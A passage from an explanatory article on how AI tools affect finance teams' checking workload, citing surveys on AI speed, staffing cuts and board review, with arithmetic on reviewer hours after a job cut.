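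Poor sourcing adds to deadline pressure. Hebbia's *7 in 10 Finance Teams Say AI Is Faster* reports that 71% of respondents found research and due diligence faster with AI. It also says that someone has to recheck everything by hand when an output can't be traced to a source, and that senior leaders' distrust of AI adds a week to live deals. Hebbia sells AI tools for finance and would benefit if buyers blamed untraceable output, but a tired analyst who has to reconstruct 40 sources overnight is likely to skip some.

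Only 3% of finance leaders in the Datarails survey said they were cutting staff because of AI. Gartner surveyed 1,303 leaders of various business functions, not only finance, and found that 23% had reduced headcount because of AI while 17% had increased it. But the mix of staff can change without any dismissals. Entrepreneur's *One-Third of All Entry-Level Hires in This Job Quit* reports that small and midsize US companies have about three senior finance and accounting staff for every entry-level hire, and that experienced staff now do much of the junior work with AI. When the finance manager prompts the AI, the company loses the separate reviewer it used to have.

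Cutting staff also adds to the work of those who remain. Four people who each spend 26% of a 40-hour week on checking provide about 42 hours a week between them. If the company removes one job and the AI produces as many drafts as before, the other three each need to spend about 14 hours, or 35% of their week, on checking. They also have to take over the departed colleague's other work. Only 5% of the leaders in the Datarails survey would send an AI-produced report to the board without human review, so companies that cut staff will probably still require the review, but reviewers are likely to spend less time on it.

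A company can measure its checking workload before deciding whether to cut a finance job. If the pump maker's staff record the hours they spend on checks for one quarter, and the checks they skip for lack of time, the CFO can see whether the team can spare someone. If nobody had time to call the distributors that quarter, the CFO would have little basis for cutting a job.
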